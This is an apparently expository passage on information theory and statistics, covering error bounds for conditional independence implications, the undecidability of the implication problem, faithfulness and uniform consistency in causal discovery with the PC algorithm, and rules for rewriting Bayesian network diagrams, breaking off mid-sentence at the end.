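Under other conditions, the error can be smaller than order √ε. If the statements (A;C|D), (A;D|C), (B;C|D) and (B;D|C) each have an error of at most ε × I(C;D), the Ingleton inequality holds up to an error of order ε log(1/ε) × I(C;D). When ε is one in a million, √ε is 0.001 but ε log₂(1/ε) is only about 0.00002. This bound also follows from a family of inequalities that Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger published in 2011. The leftover term in that family roughly halves each time the multipliers grow by 1/2, while the one in Matúš's family shrinks only like 1/m.

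### Fixing the number of values

If we fix the number of values each variable can take, every valid implication has some error bound, even if it fails for limits of entropies. The joint distributions then form a closed and bounded set, and the errors are continuous functions on it. For any tolerance δ > 0, the distributions whose conclusion error is at least δ also form a closed and bounded set, so the premise error has a minimum η on that set. Because the implication is valid, η is positive. Any distribution with a premise error below η therefore has a conclusion error below δ.

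The argument also covers implications that are valid only for the given numbers of values, but it doesn't show how small η is. Independence statements are polynomial equations in the probabilities, such as p(a,b,c)p(c) = p(a,c)p(b,c), so a theorem of Łojasiewicz on polynomials bounds the conclusion's error by a constant times some positive power of the premise error. In the four-variable example the power is 1/2, but in general we don't know it in advance. We can estimate η by minimising the premise error numerically among distributions with a conclusion error of δ or more. But a search that stops at a local minimum overestimates η and makes the implication look safer than it is.

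Fixing the number of values each variable can take does not give a bound for the intersection property. The property holds for strictly positive distributions, but these don't form a closed set, since noisy copies of a coin can converge to exact ones. Among strictly positive distributions with a conclusion error of at least 1/2, the premise error can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, though never zero. If every pair (b,c) must have a probability of at least m, the set is closed and a bound exists, in line with the constant M/m found earlier.

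The same check applies to any other side condition in a proof. Conditions such as "every probability is at least 0.01" and "X has at least half a bit of entropy" still hold in the limit. The argument doesn't apply to conditions such as "every probability is positive", "X is not constant" and "the graph of possible pairs is connected", because they may fail in the limit.

### Implications that may fail for limits

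The worst case is an implication that holds for every distribution but fails at some almost entropic point. There is then a sequence of distributions whose premise error tends to zero while their joint entropy stays bounded and their conclusion error stays above a fixed level, so even the bound with an entropy term fails. The numbers of values the variables can take must grow without limit along this sequence, because the previous argument gives a bound when those numbers are fixed.

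Kaced and Romashchenko proved that two pairs of conditions guarantee the Ingleton inequality for distributions but not for almost entropic points. One is Zhang and Yeung's pair, (A;B) and (A;B|C), and the other is (A;B|C) with the condition that A and B determine C. For Zhang and Yeung's pair, they start from many copies of the example with the line C, the parabola D and the points A and B. In each copy, (A;B|C) holds exactly and (A;B) has an error of (log₂ q)/q bits. They then replace A with a compressed version A′ that is almost independent of B but, together with B, determines A. In the limit both conditions hold exactly, so the inequality would require I(C;D) to be at most I(C;D|A′) + I(C;D|B). For q = 13, I(C;D) is 0.923 bits, I(C;D|A′) is at most 0.285 bits and I(C;D|B) is zero, so the inequality fails.

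This refutes a conditional inequality, but not an implication between independence statements. To conclude (C;D) from the inequality, we also need (C;D|A) and (C;D|B) as premises, and (C;D|A′) has an error in the limit. If the compression is random, this error is exactly the one we removed from (A;B). A′ together with C, or with D, still determines A, so

I(C;D|A′) = I(C;D|A) + H(A) − H(A′) = 0 + I(A;B).

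The compression only moves the error from one premise to another, leaving the premise error unchanged. So the example doesn't show whether Zhang and Yeung's implication, whose premises are (A;B), (A;B|C), (C;D|A) and (C;D|B), holds for limits. The implication in which A and B also determine C includes all four premises, so it holds for limits if theirs does.

Kaced and Romashchenko left open whether the inequality holds for almost entropic points that satisfy (A;B|C) and (B;D|C), and the question still seems to be open. Their other results do settle the corresponding implication, which has the additional premises (C;D|A), (C;D|B) and (A;B). Its premises include those of Kenig and Suciu's example with C and D swapped, so the implication holds for almost entropic points and has the square-root bound.

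That leaves Zhang and Yeung's implication. If it fails for limits, it has no bound with an entropy term. If it holds for limits, Kenig and Suciu's theorem supplies a k for every t, but the example with the line and the parabola forces k to be enormous. The joint entropy there is less than 5 log₂ q bits, so k must satisfy

1 − 1/q ≤ k × (log₂ q)/q + t × 5 log₂ q.

For t = 0.01, taking a prime q near 1,000 shows that Zhang and Yeung's implication needs k to be at least 50, close to the 51.5 that is enough in Kenig and Suciu's example. For t = 0.001, taking a prime q near 2¹⁰⁰ shows that Zhang and Yeung's implication needs k to be more than 10²⁷, while 501.5 is enough in Kenig and Suciu's example.

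## What no finite list of rules and no algorithm can settle

The semi-graphoid rules derive every independence that follows from a single Bayesian network, and the linear program finds every implication that follows from the Shannon inequalities. Some valid implications can't be found by either method. We can add rules or inequalities to cover particular ones, but no finite list of rules and no algorithm can identify every valid implication.

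### An infinite family of rules

Milan Studený showed in 1992 that no finite list of rules is enough to derive every valid implication. According to *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (Kühne and Yashfe, 2022), Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz had conjectured in the 1980s that one such list, the semi-graphoid rules, would be enough, which Studený disproved in 1989.

One implication that the semi-graphoid rules miss came up with the office example: (A;B), (C;D|A), (C;D|B) and (A;B|CD) together imply (C;D). It holds with constant 1 because

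I(A;B) + I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B|CD) = I(C;D) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|AB).

Contraction is the only semi-graphoid rule that combines two statements, and no two of these premises have the form it needs. We could add this implication to the list as a new rule, but Studený found an infinite family of further ones. For every k ≥ 3, the statements

(A;B₁|B₂), (A;B₂|B₃), …, (A;Bₖ|B₁)

together imply the reversed statements

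(A;B₂|B₁), (A;B₃|B₂), …, (A;B₁|Bₖ).

To prove this, apply the chain rule to each neighbouring pair in both orders:

I(A;Bᵢ|Bᵢ₊₁) = I(A;BᵢBᵢ₊₁) − I(A;Bᵢ₊₁),

I(A;Bᵢ₊₁|Bᵢ) = I(A;BᵢBᵢ₊₁) − I(A;Bᵢ).

Summing either line around the whole cycle subtracts every I(A;Bᵢ) exactly once. The reversed statements therefore have the same total error as the premises, and each holds with constant 1 for every k.

For example, let A be a fair coin. B₃ is a copy of A, B₂ is a copy of B₃ and B₁ is a copy of B₂, and each copy is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time. The premises (A;B₁|B₂) and (A;B₂|B₃) hold exactly, and (A;B₃|B₁) has an error of 0.333 bits. Of the reversed statements, (A;B₁|B₃) holds exactly, and (A;B₂|B₁) and (A;B₃|B₂) have errors of 0.122 and 0.211 bits, which add up to 0.333.

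Why can't a finite list of rules produce the whole family? Let r be the largest number of premises that any rule in the list has, and take k greater than r. Each use of a rule then leaves out at least one statement of the cycle. We can number the variables so that the missing one is (A;Bₖ|B₁). The others imply nothing new, because for every further statement between single variables there is a distribution that satisfies them and violates it:

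- For a statement about two of the B's, let those two be copies of a fair coin and all other variables constant.
- For (A;Bᵢ), let all the variables be copies of one coin.
- For a reversed statement (A;Bᵢ₊₁|Bᵢ) with i < k, let A and Bᵢ₊₁, …, Bₖ be copies of one coin and the rest constant.
- For any other statement (A;Bᵢ|S), let A, Bᵢ and the variables in S be fair bits that are independent except that their sum is even, and let the rest be constant.

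A statement about larger groups always implies at least one new statement between single variables, so it can't follow either. The rules in the list therefore give us only the statements we started with, never the reversed ones.

A computer can still find the implications in this family. Each one follows from the chain rule, so the linear program proves each separately. The error is also unaffected, since the constant is 1 for all of them.

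### The search for an algorithm

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. In 1993, Dan Geiger and Judea Pearl asked whether the implication problem is undecidable. The problem is to decide whether a given conclusion holds in every distribution that satisfies a given set of premises.

If we limit the number of values each variable can take, the independence statements become polynomial equations in finitely many probabilities, and a method due to Alfred Tarski decides whether any solution violates the conclusion. Repeating this with limits of 2, 3, 4 and so on eventually finds a counterexample to every false implication, as Makowski (2024) explains in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities*. *Decision Problems in Information Theory* also proves that such a search exists. If the implication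 is true, however, the search never ends, so it cannot confirm that the implication holds.

*The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication with a Binary Constraint* (Li, 2021) gave the first undecidability result, proving that conditional independence implication is undecidable when one particular variable must be binary and the others are unrestricted. This is surprising because the problem is decidable when the number of values each variable can take is bounded.

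Li's proof uses square tiles with coloured edges, which can't be rotated and must be laid so that touching edges match. No algorithm can tell, for every finite set of such tiles, whether they can cover the plane in a repeating pattern. Li's premises make the variables describe such a pattern, so that a pattern gives a counterexample to the implication. The binary variable helps to build the grid for the tiles. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are uniform, the binary variable is independent of each, and any two of the three determine the third. Then each value of X₁ can occur with exactly two values of X₂, and vice versa, so the graph of possible pairs consists of closed loops. Li uses loops like these to build a grid that wraps around at its edges.

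A year later, Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, removed the extra condition and answered Geiger and Pearl's question by proving that the general problem is undecidable. Kühne and Yashfe independently proved the same result. They worked with matroids, which are polymatroids whose values are whole numbers and in which no single variable has a value above 1. They showed that an algorithm for deciding implications could also determine whether a given matroid is a multiple of the entropies of some distribution, and that no algorithm can determine this.

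So no computable formula gives a limit, based on the premises, on how many values a counterexample may need. If one did, we could stop the search at that limit and would have an algorithm for deciding implication. Finding no counterexample even with a million values per variable is therefore not a proof, although it may be reassuring.

### Encoding algebra in independence statements

Li's 2022 proof translates equations into independence statements. A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element e. The word problem for finite monoids is to decide whether an equation follows from a list of others, such as x·y = z, in every finite monoid. For example, if x·y = e, then y·x = e in every finite monoid, though not in every infinite one. Yuri Gurevich proved in 1966 that no algorithm can solve this problem for every list of equations.

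The translation goes as follows.

1. Suppose that three variables are pairwise independent and that any two determine the third, as in the parity example. Then each takes all its values with equal probability, and all three have the same number of values.
2. Take three independent variables A₁, A₂ and A₃ and four more, A₁₂, A₁₃, A₂₃ and A₁₂₃. Impose the condition in step 1 on the triples (A₁, A₂, A₁₂), (A₁, A₃, A₁₃), (A₂, A₃, A₂₃), (A₁, A₂₃, A₁₂₃), (A₂, A₁₃, A₁₂₃) and (A₃, A₁₂, A₁₂₃). We can then rename the values as elements of a finite abelian group, a set with an addition like that of the hours on a clock, so that A₁₂ = A₁ + A₂, A₁₂₃ = A₁ + A₂ + A₃, and so on. There are three ways to reach A₁₂₃, and because they agree, the addition is associative and commutative.
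3. An endomorphism is a map g from the group to itself with g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). Represent it by the variable A₁ − g(A₂). A few more independence statements, with some auxiliary variables, guarantee that a variable has this form.
4. Let U₁ = A₁ − g₁(A₂), U₂ = A₂ − g₂(A₃) and U₃ = A₁ − g₃(A₃). Since U₁ + g₁(U₂) = A₁ − g₁(g₂(A₃)), the variables U₁ and U₂ together determine U₃ exactly when g₃ is g₂ followed by g₁.
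5. Every finite monoid is contained in the endomorphisms of some finite abelian group, with composition as multiplication. An equation x·y = z therefore becomes a statement that two variables determine a third.

For example, let g₁ be doubling and g₂ be tripling modulo 5. Then U₁ = A₁ − 2A₂ and U₂ = A₂ − 3A₃, so U₁ + 2U₂ = A₁ − 6A₃ = A₁ − A₃. U₁ and U₂ therefore determine A₁ − A₃, which represents the identity map, but they give no information about A₁ − 2A₃, which represents doubling.

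The resulting implication is valid exactly when the equation follows in every finite monoid, so an algorithm that decides implications would also solve the word problem for finite monoids. Li's theorem holds even if the groups of variables in each statement can't overlap, a restriction that rules out writing "A determines B" directly as (B;B|A).

### Two Bayesian networks

For a single Bayesian network, d-separation finds all the implied independencies in time proportional to the number of arrows. If a distribution fits two networks, perhaps because two experts each drew one, the networks together can imply statements that neither implies alone. For example, the chain W → X → Y → Z gives (WX;Z|Y). If a second network gives (WX;Y), then (WX;YZ) follows by contraction. If the networks have errors of 0.01 and 0.02 bits, this conclusion has an error of at most 0.03 bits.

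*A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (Li, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two given Bayesian networks together imply a given conditional independence statement, even if the statement involves only three single variables. Any finite set of rules for combining two network diagrams therefore misses some of the independencies they imply.

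The earlier theorem doesn't give this result directly, because translating a long list of equations would take many networks, and Li could use only two. A network also can't force one variable to determine another, since fully independent variables fit every network.

Li gets around this by putting U → Y → Z in one network and U → Z → Y in the other. Z then gives no further information about U once Y is known, and vice versa. These premises of the intersection property imply that Y and Z carry the same information about U. That information is a variable T that Y and Z each determine. Li imposes the dependencies on variables like T instead of on the nodes of the networks. Each T has many copies, one for each dependency, so a single network can hold them all.

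The proof also uses counting to replace many independence statements with dependencies. Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be independent and uniform with ten values each, so their 1,000 combinations are equally likely. If V₄, V₅ and some third variable have ten values each and together determine the values of V₁, V₂ and V₃, their own 1,000 possible combinations must also be equally likely, so V₄ and V₅ are independent.

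Small errors can ruin this construction, because T is the same kind of variable as the common part in the river example, which disappeared when one commuter crossed the river. Li's theorem is about networks that fit exactly, so it leaves open whether an algorithm could find which consequences of two networks have an error bound with some constant.

Li also describes how to construct two networks and a statement such that ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor disprove that the networks imply the statement, assuming ZFC is consistent. The construction starts from a computer program that never halts, though ZFC cannot prove this. Li notes that the networks would be enormous.

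### Variables with a limited number of values

If we fix the number of values that each variable can take, the problem is decidable but still hard. With n binary variables, Tarski's method involves 2ⁿ unknown probabilities, which is 32 for five variables and over a million for twenty. Makowski notes that the memory this approach needs grows at most exponentially with the size of the input.

Makowski proved that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem where a computer can check a proof of a "no" answer in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve it in time that grows only like a power of the input size. This hardness result holds even when all the variables are binary, a case other researchers had hoped would be easier.

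The proof adapts Li's tiling construction, which is based on the problem of whether a set of tiles, starting with a given one in the corner, can fill a square of a given size. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a square with a million tiles along each side, so a short list of premises can describe a huge tiling problem.

### Three questions about one implication

Someone who wants an error bound can ask three questions about an implication. For polymatroids, solving the linear program answers all three, and every implication that holds exactly has a constant. For distributions, the answers can differ.

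| Question | Status for distributions | What we can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exact implication hold? | Undecidable | Find a counterexample by search if it is false |
| Does a given constant k work? | Apparently open | Rule out k by search if it is too small |
| Does any constant work? | Undecidable | Confirm it if the linear program has a finite maximum |

The second question is whether a single linear inequality between entropies holds for every distribution. Li's 2022 theorem covers inequalities that hold under a condition, such as zero premise error, but not unconditional ones. If k is too small, some distribution violates the inequality, and so does a nearby one whose probabilities are all rational, so trying all rational distributions one by one will eventually find a violation. Tarski's method doesn't settle the second question even if the variables have a limited number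 of values, because the inequality contains logarithms.

The third question is undecidable because of a more recent theorem. *On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* (Yashfe, 2025) proves that no algorithm can tell whether a given matroid is almost entropic. Yashfe notes that approximate implication is therefore undecidable, citing the earlier work with Kühne for this step. Here is one way to see it.

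1. Take a matroid that doesn't split into independent parts. As premises, use every independence statement and functional dependency that has error zero in the matroid. As the conclusion, say that one of the variables is constant, which is false in the matroid, with an error of 1.
2. If the matroid is almost entropic, some distributions have entropies as close to it as we like. Their premise errors approach zero while the conclusion's error approaches 1, so no constant works.
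3. If the matroid is not almost entropic, no almost entropic point satisfies all the premises except the one where every entropy is zero. This is because the only polymatroids that satisfy them are multiples of the matroid.
4. In that case, consider the almost entropic points with a joint entropy of 1. They form a closed and bounded set on which the premise error is never zero, so it has a positive minimum η. By scaling, the premise error of any distribution is at least η times its joint entropy. The conclusion's error is at most the joint entropy, so the constant 1/η works.

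A constant therefore exists exactly when the matroid is not almost entropic. An algorithm for the third question would decide which matroids are almost entropic, and Yashfe proved that no algorithm can do this.

Kenig and Suciu's weaker bound, which adds a small multiple of the joint entropy, exists exactly when the implication holds for all almost entropic points. By the same argument, no algorithm can decide whether such a bound exists either.

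### Cases we can decide

These theorems are about methods that must work for any number of variables. For a fixed number, there are only finitely many implications, so a finite table could list which ones hold, although it may be that nobody knows how to fill it in. František Matúš and Studený completed this table for four variables in the 1990s.

For larger problems, we can rely on the following methods.

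| Premises | How to decide the implication | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive basis of one Bayesian network | d-separation | 1 |
| Saturated statements and functional dependencies | Test on two-row tables | 1 for a functional dependency, otherwise at most n/2 |
| Marginal statements | Linear program | At most n/2 |
| Any, if the linear program has a finite maximum | Linear program | The maximum |
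| Any, with few variables and few values each | Polynomial equations | May not exist |

A small change in the premises can make a decidable implication problem undecidable. According to Studený's *Contribution of František Matúš to the research on conditional independence* (2020), Matúš characterized functional dependencies and unconditional independence by rules. But Li proved in 2024 that the problem becomes undecidable if we combine functional dependencies with just two statements that a group of variables is mutually independent.

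Even when the test on two-row tables can't prove an implication, it can disprove one, because an implication that fails the test is false for any kind of premise. *On the Conditional Independence Implication Problem* (Niepert, Van Gucht and Gyssens, 2008) gives an equivalent criterion. It assigns to each statement (A;B|C) the sets of variables that contain all of C but neither all of A nor all of B. These are exactly the sets of columns on which the two rows of a table that violates the statement can agree. If any of the conclusion's sets is missing from the premises' sets, the implication is false. Since there can be exponentially many sets, the paper also gives approximate versions of the test that run in polynomial time.

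Passing the test proves the implication if all the statements are stable, which means that they remain true when we condition on more variables. In the office example, the premises (A;B), (C;D|A) and (C;D|B) pass the test but don't imply (C;D). If (A;B) is stable, however, (A;B|CD) also holds, and adding it as a fourth premise implies (C;D) with constant 1. To use that bound, we also have to measure the error of (A;B|CD), because it can be large even when the error of (A;B) is small.

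## Inferring graph structure from approximate independencies

So far we have asked what follows from a given list of independence statements. Learning a graph from data is the reverse task. We measure which independencies seem to hold in a sample and then look for a directed graph that would explain them.

### Faithfulness

A graph implies certain conditional independencies, but a distribution that fits it may have others. A distribution is *faithful* to a graph if its only conditional independencies are those given by d-separation. Unless we assume faithfulness, data can never rule out a graph with an arrow between every two variables, because such a graph fits every distribution. Under faithfulness, two variables have no arrow between them exactly when they are independent given some set of the other variables.

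Several graphs may remain. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply (X;Z|Y) and no other independence, so no independence test can tell them apart. They form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs with the same d-separations. The collider X → Y ← Z is alone in its class, since no other graph has (X;Z) as its only independence.

Faithfulness is a strong assumption. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) cite Matúš and Studený's finding that there are 18,300 patterns of independence among four variables. Directed graphs can represent fewer than 1,000 of them faithfully. The usual defence is that in a linear model an extra independence requires the coefficients to cancel exactly, and the set of coefficients that do so has volume zero. Robins and colleagues add that researchers already rely on faithfulness whenever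 they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small.

However, some systems cancel effects by design. Cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so the indoor temperature may hardly depend on the weather. Even where exact cancellation has zero probability, near-cancellation has positive probability.

### A strong effect with a weak correlation

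Let X and two noise terms be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let

Y = X + noise,

Z = Y − 0.95X + noise.

The graph has the arrows X → Y, X → Z and Y → Z. If we raise X by one unit and hold Y fixed, Z falls by 0.95. But raising X also raises Y by one unit, which raises Z by one unit, so Z rises by only 0.05 in total.

The correlation between X and Z is 0.05/√2.0025 ≈ 0.035. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), so I(X;Z) is 0.0009 bits. Given Y, however, Z has a variance of 1.451, and learning X reduces this to 1, so I(X;Z|Y) = ½ log₂ 1.451 ≈ 0.27 bits, about 300 times I(X;Z).

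The distribution is faithful because no independence holds exactly. But removing every edge with a measured dependence below 0.001 bits would remove the edge between X and Z, however much data one had.

This is wrong because removing an arrow U → V increases the diagram error by I(U;V|other parents of V), which is 0.27 bits for X → Z. The 0.0009 bits are the diagram error of a different graph, X → Y ← Z, which also reverses the arrow between Y and Z.

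To find out how much data we need to detect the weak correlation, we can use Fisher's z-test, which transforms a sample correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With n observations, the result is roughly normal with variance 1/(n − 3). A test at the 5 per cent level then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)²/0.0353² ≈ 6,300

observations to detect the dependence between X and Z 80 per cent of the time. With 1,000 observations it misses the dependence about 80 per cent of the time. The partial correlation of X and Z given Y is −0.56, and 24 observations are enough to detect that. If we change the coefficient from −0.95 to −0.99, the unconditional test needs about 157,000 observations.

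A better test could not avoid this with small samples. Consider a second distribution in which X and Z have the same marginal distributions but are independent, and Y depends on them as before. The KL divergence between the two distributions is I(X;Z) per observation, which totals 0.09 bits for 100 observations. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most 0.18, so a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate under the second distribution detects the real dependence at most 23 per cent of the time. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (2025) also proves lower bounds on the sample size for testing conditional independence, by reducing the problem to testing unconditional independence.

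### Why no sample size is large enough

A procedure is *pointwise consistent* if, for each distribution, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if one sample size guarantees a small probability of error for all distributions, leaving aside effects too small to matter. A researcher who doesn't know the distribution can choose a large enough sample size in advance only if the procedure is uniformly consistent.

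Robins and colleagues proved that faithfulness allows pointwise but not uniform consistency, because for every sample size there are two distributions with very different causal effects that we can't reliably tell apart from the data. If we change the coefficient in the example from −0.95 to −0.9999 and take a million observations, no event differs in probability by more than 0.036 between the actual distribution and its twin. The twin is faithful to X → Y ← Z, where Y has no effect on Z, whereas in the actual model raising Y by one unit raises Z by one unit. A procedure that correctly reports "no effect" for the twin 95 per cent of the time will wrongly report it for the actual model at least 91 per cent of the time. The same problem arises in larger samples if the coefficient is closer to −1.

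Procedures of this kind may answer "no conclusion", and one that always did so would never be wrong, but it would also be useless.

Unobserved common causes create the same problem even if we know the order of events. Suppose that smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, and that an unobserved factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers the disease measure by 0.8. The covariance between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so smoking looks harmless. Robins and colleagues show that in this setting no test is uniformly consistent and no valid confidence interval shrinks to the true effect.

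Uniformly consistent tests do exist for randomised experiments. They also exist if we know the time order and observe all the common causes, as long as these take only finitely many values. In the example with X, Y and Z, if we knew the order, we would know to test (X;Z|Y), which takes only 24 observations.

### How many models strong faithfulness excludes

One way to recover uniform consistency is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, call a normal distribution *λ-strong-faithful* to a graph if, whenever a set C does not d-separate two variables, their partial correlation given C exceeds λ in absolute value. They proved that under this assumption, for any fixed λ > 0, some procedure identifies the Markov equivalence class with uniform consistency. A partial correlation of 0.1 corresponds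 to a conditional mutual information of 0.007 bits, and one of 0.01 to 0.00007 bits. The distribution of X, Y and Z satisfies the condition for λ = 0.01 but not for λ = 0.1.

They also studied a weaker assumption, that every partial correlation between two variables is at least k times the direct effect of one on the other. This rules out strong effects with weak correlations but still allows weak arrows, and a weak arrow in one part of a graph can hide evidence about a strong one elsewhere. So an algorithm has to return "no conclusion" whenever the relevant correlations are too small.

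Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how much strong faithfulness excludes in linear models with noise of variance 1 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The coefficients that produce an extra independence form surfaces in the space of coefficients, and strong faithfulness excludes a layer around each surface. Our example lies in one of these layers.

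The table gives the proportion of models with ten variables that violate the condition. The first row comes from simulations of 10,000 random graphs in which each variable has two neighbours on average. The other rows are lower bounds calculated with formulas from Uhler and colleagues.

| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sparse graphs (simulated) | Nearly 1 | About 0.9 | About 0.7 |
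| Tree | At least 0.61 | At least 0.09 | At least 0.009 |
| Single cycle, ignoring directions | At least 0.99 | At least 0.37 | At least 0.04 |
| One variable acting on another through eight others | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 | At least 0.64 |

In a tree, only one route joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel, and the bound is the chance that some arrow has a coefficient smaller than λ in absolute value. In the graphs of the last row, many routes join the variables, and their effects can cancel in many ways. When Uhler and colleagues required every coefficient to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value, far fewer trees violated the condition. The requirement made hardly any difference for the graphs in the last row, because their routes can nearly cancel even when every arrow is strong.

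With a fixed number of variables, a sample of size n allows a λ of the order of 1/√n, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 observations and 0.01 for 10,000. About 90 per cent of the sparse ten-variable models violate the condition even at λ = 0.01.

These proportions depend on how we draw the coefficients, and Uhler and colleagues note that the proportions would be higher if more coefficients were close to zero. They also count a model as a violation if a single partial correlation is too small, though this may affect only a small part of the learned graph.

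### How one wrong deletion spreads

The PC algorithm, developed by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, is the standard way to build a graph from independence tests.

1. Put an undirected edge between every two variables.
2. Test each pair for independence, first unconditionally, then given one variable that is currently a neighbour of either, then given two, and so on. Remove the edge at the first independence found and record the set C that produced it.
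3. Wherever A – B – D remains with no edge between A and D, direct both edges into B if B isn't in the set recorded for A and D.
4. Direct any other edge whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

With 1,000 observations of X, Y and Z, step 2 usually removes the edge between X and Z without conditioning on anything. Since Y isn't in the recorded set, step 3 gives X → Y ← Z. The resulting graph is missing one strong arrow and reverses another.

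*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) uses a similar cancellation to show that such an error can be invisible in both the test results and the output graph. Further tests may not help either. If X and Z are independent, the chain rule gives I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), so if X and Y are dependent, they must also be dependent given Z. A test that confirms this adds no evidence for the graph. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) warns that counting such redundant tests can make a wrong graph look better supported, but also shows that extra tests can sometimes correct errors.

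Wrongly deleting an edge can also leave a false edge elsewhere. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with exact cancellation. Adding a fourth variable, W = Y − 0.95X + independent noise, gives a near-cancelling version. Z and W are independent given X and Y together, but not given either one alone.

If the algorithm removes both X – Z and X – W, X is no longer a neighbour of Z or W, so the algorithm never tests (Z;W|XY). It does test (Z;W|Y), but that statement has an error of 0.073 bits, which is easy to detect with 1,000 observations. The algorithm therefore keeps the edge between Z and W, although neither variable affects the other.

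A cancellation does no harm if the algorithm never runs the test it would affect. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which two variables become independent only when we condition on their common effect. Its algorithm identifies the common effect as downstream, leaves it out of later conditioning sets, and so recovers the correct class of graphs.

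### Weaker assumptions and error guarantees

Several methods limit particular kinds of error instead of recovering the whole graph. The conservative PC algorithm tries all the conditioning sets among a pair's neighbours and marks a direction as ambiguous when the sets that make the pair look independent imply different directions. This doesn't help with X, Y and Z, because only the empty conditioning set makes X and Z look independent.

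Jahn and colleagues go further with their *m-conservative* PC algorithm. It first builds an undirected graph joining any two variables that are dependent given all the others. Then, for each pair of variables, it chooses conditioning sets from the variables within m steps of either one. In the four-variable example, this undirected graph has every edge except Z–W, so the algorithm does test (Z;W|XY) and removes the false edge.

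For linear normal models without unobserved common causes, they prove that the expected proportion of false discoveries is at most

(Δ + 1)α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level and p is the probability that the undirected graph misses an edge. With Δ = 3 and α = p = 0.01, the bound is 0.05. For m = 1, the proof assumes only that variables joined by an arrow remain dependent given all the others, and larger values of m need even less. In simulations with ten variables, apparent violations of faithfulness were very common, but violations of the condition for m = 2 were rare.

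The bound has two limits. If two neighbouring variables are only very weakly dependent given all the others, the undirected graph will probably miss their edge, so p won't be small. The bound also covers only false discoveries, meaning dependences that the learned graph implies and the true graph doesn't. The learned graph X → Y ← Z contains none, because the true graph makes every pair dependent under every condition, so the guarantee doesn't rule out its missing arrow or its reversed one.

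Shaska and Mitra (2025), in *Causal Link Discovery with Unequal Edge Error Tolerance*, let the user limit one kind of edge error while minimising the other. Their algorithm for linear models with normal noise guarantees a limit on the false positive rate for finite samples. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) uses expert guesses to decide the order of the tests but not their results, so each test remains statistically valid. The order does not affect the error with X, Y and Z if the unconditional tests come first, as in PC.

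*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) recovers uniform consistency under an assumption that is weaker than strong faithfulness and concerns only triples of variables that are all joined to each other, but its procedure leaves some features of the graph undecided. In our example, X, Y and Z form such a triple, so the assumption excludes the example unless k is very small. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, research on measuring how badly data violate assumptions like these is still at an early stage.

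### What a small diagram error guarantees

Once we have a graph, we can measure the errors of its recursive basis and add them up. By Kenig's theorem, every d-separation in the graph has an error of at most that total. This holds however we found the graph, and it doesn't require faithfulness.

In the example, the wrong graph X → Y ← Z has a diagram error of 0.0009 bits. The wrong four-variable graph, in which X, Z and W all point to Y and an edge joins Z and W, has a diagram error of 0.0012 bits. Both graphs fit the data very well. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the three-variable graph predicts are off by at most 0.018.

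Its causal predictions are much worse. When fitted to the data, the graph predicts that raising Z by one unit raises Y by half a unit, and that raising Y does nothing to Z. In fact, raising Z does nothing to Y, and raising Y by one unit raises Z by one unit.

The diagram error can be large even when every statement that an algorithm accepted has a small error. In the three-bit parity example, PC removes all the edges because every pair is exactly independent, but the empty graph has a diagram error of 1 bit. PC implicitly relies on composition, which holds for every faithful distribution but, like the intersection property, has no error bound. As we saw, undirected graphs built from pairwise tests have the same problem.

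We should therefore measure the recursive basis directly, after choosing the graph. For discrete variables, the estimates tend to be too high if the sample is small. For example, if a binary variable has two binary parents and four other binary predecessors, the estimated error of its premise averages about 0.04 bits with 1,000 observations, even when the premise holds exactly.

Using the same data to choose the graph and to measure its errors pushes the estimates down, because we chose the graph partly for independencies that happened to hold more closely in that sample than they really do. It is safer to set aside part of the data for measuring the errors.

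## Rewriting Bayesian network diagrams with error terms

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives rules for deriving a new diagram from one or more diagrams whose errors for the same distribution are known. Each rule also bounds the new diagram's error. Their *Natural Latents* proves three of the rules again.

As before, the diagram error is a sum with one term per variable, I(variable; other predecessors | parents). We call this term the variable's *local error*.

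A variable may appear twice in a diagram. For example, the diagram Y ← X → Y means that X determines Y, and its error is I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X).

### Re-rooting a chain

The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ makes the same claim as X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ → X₄. We can choose any variable in a chain as the root and point all the arrows away from it. To prove this, move the root one step at a time, using

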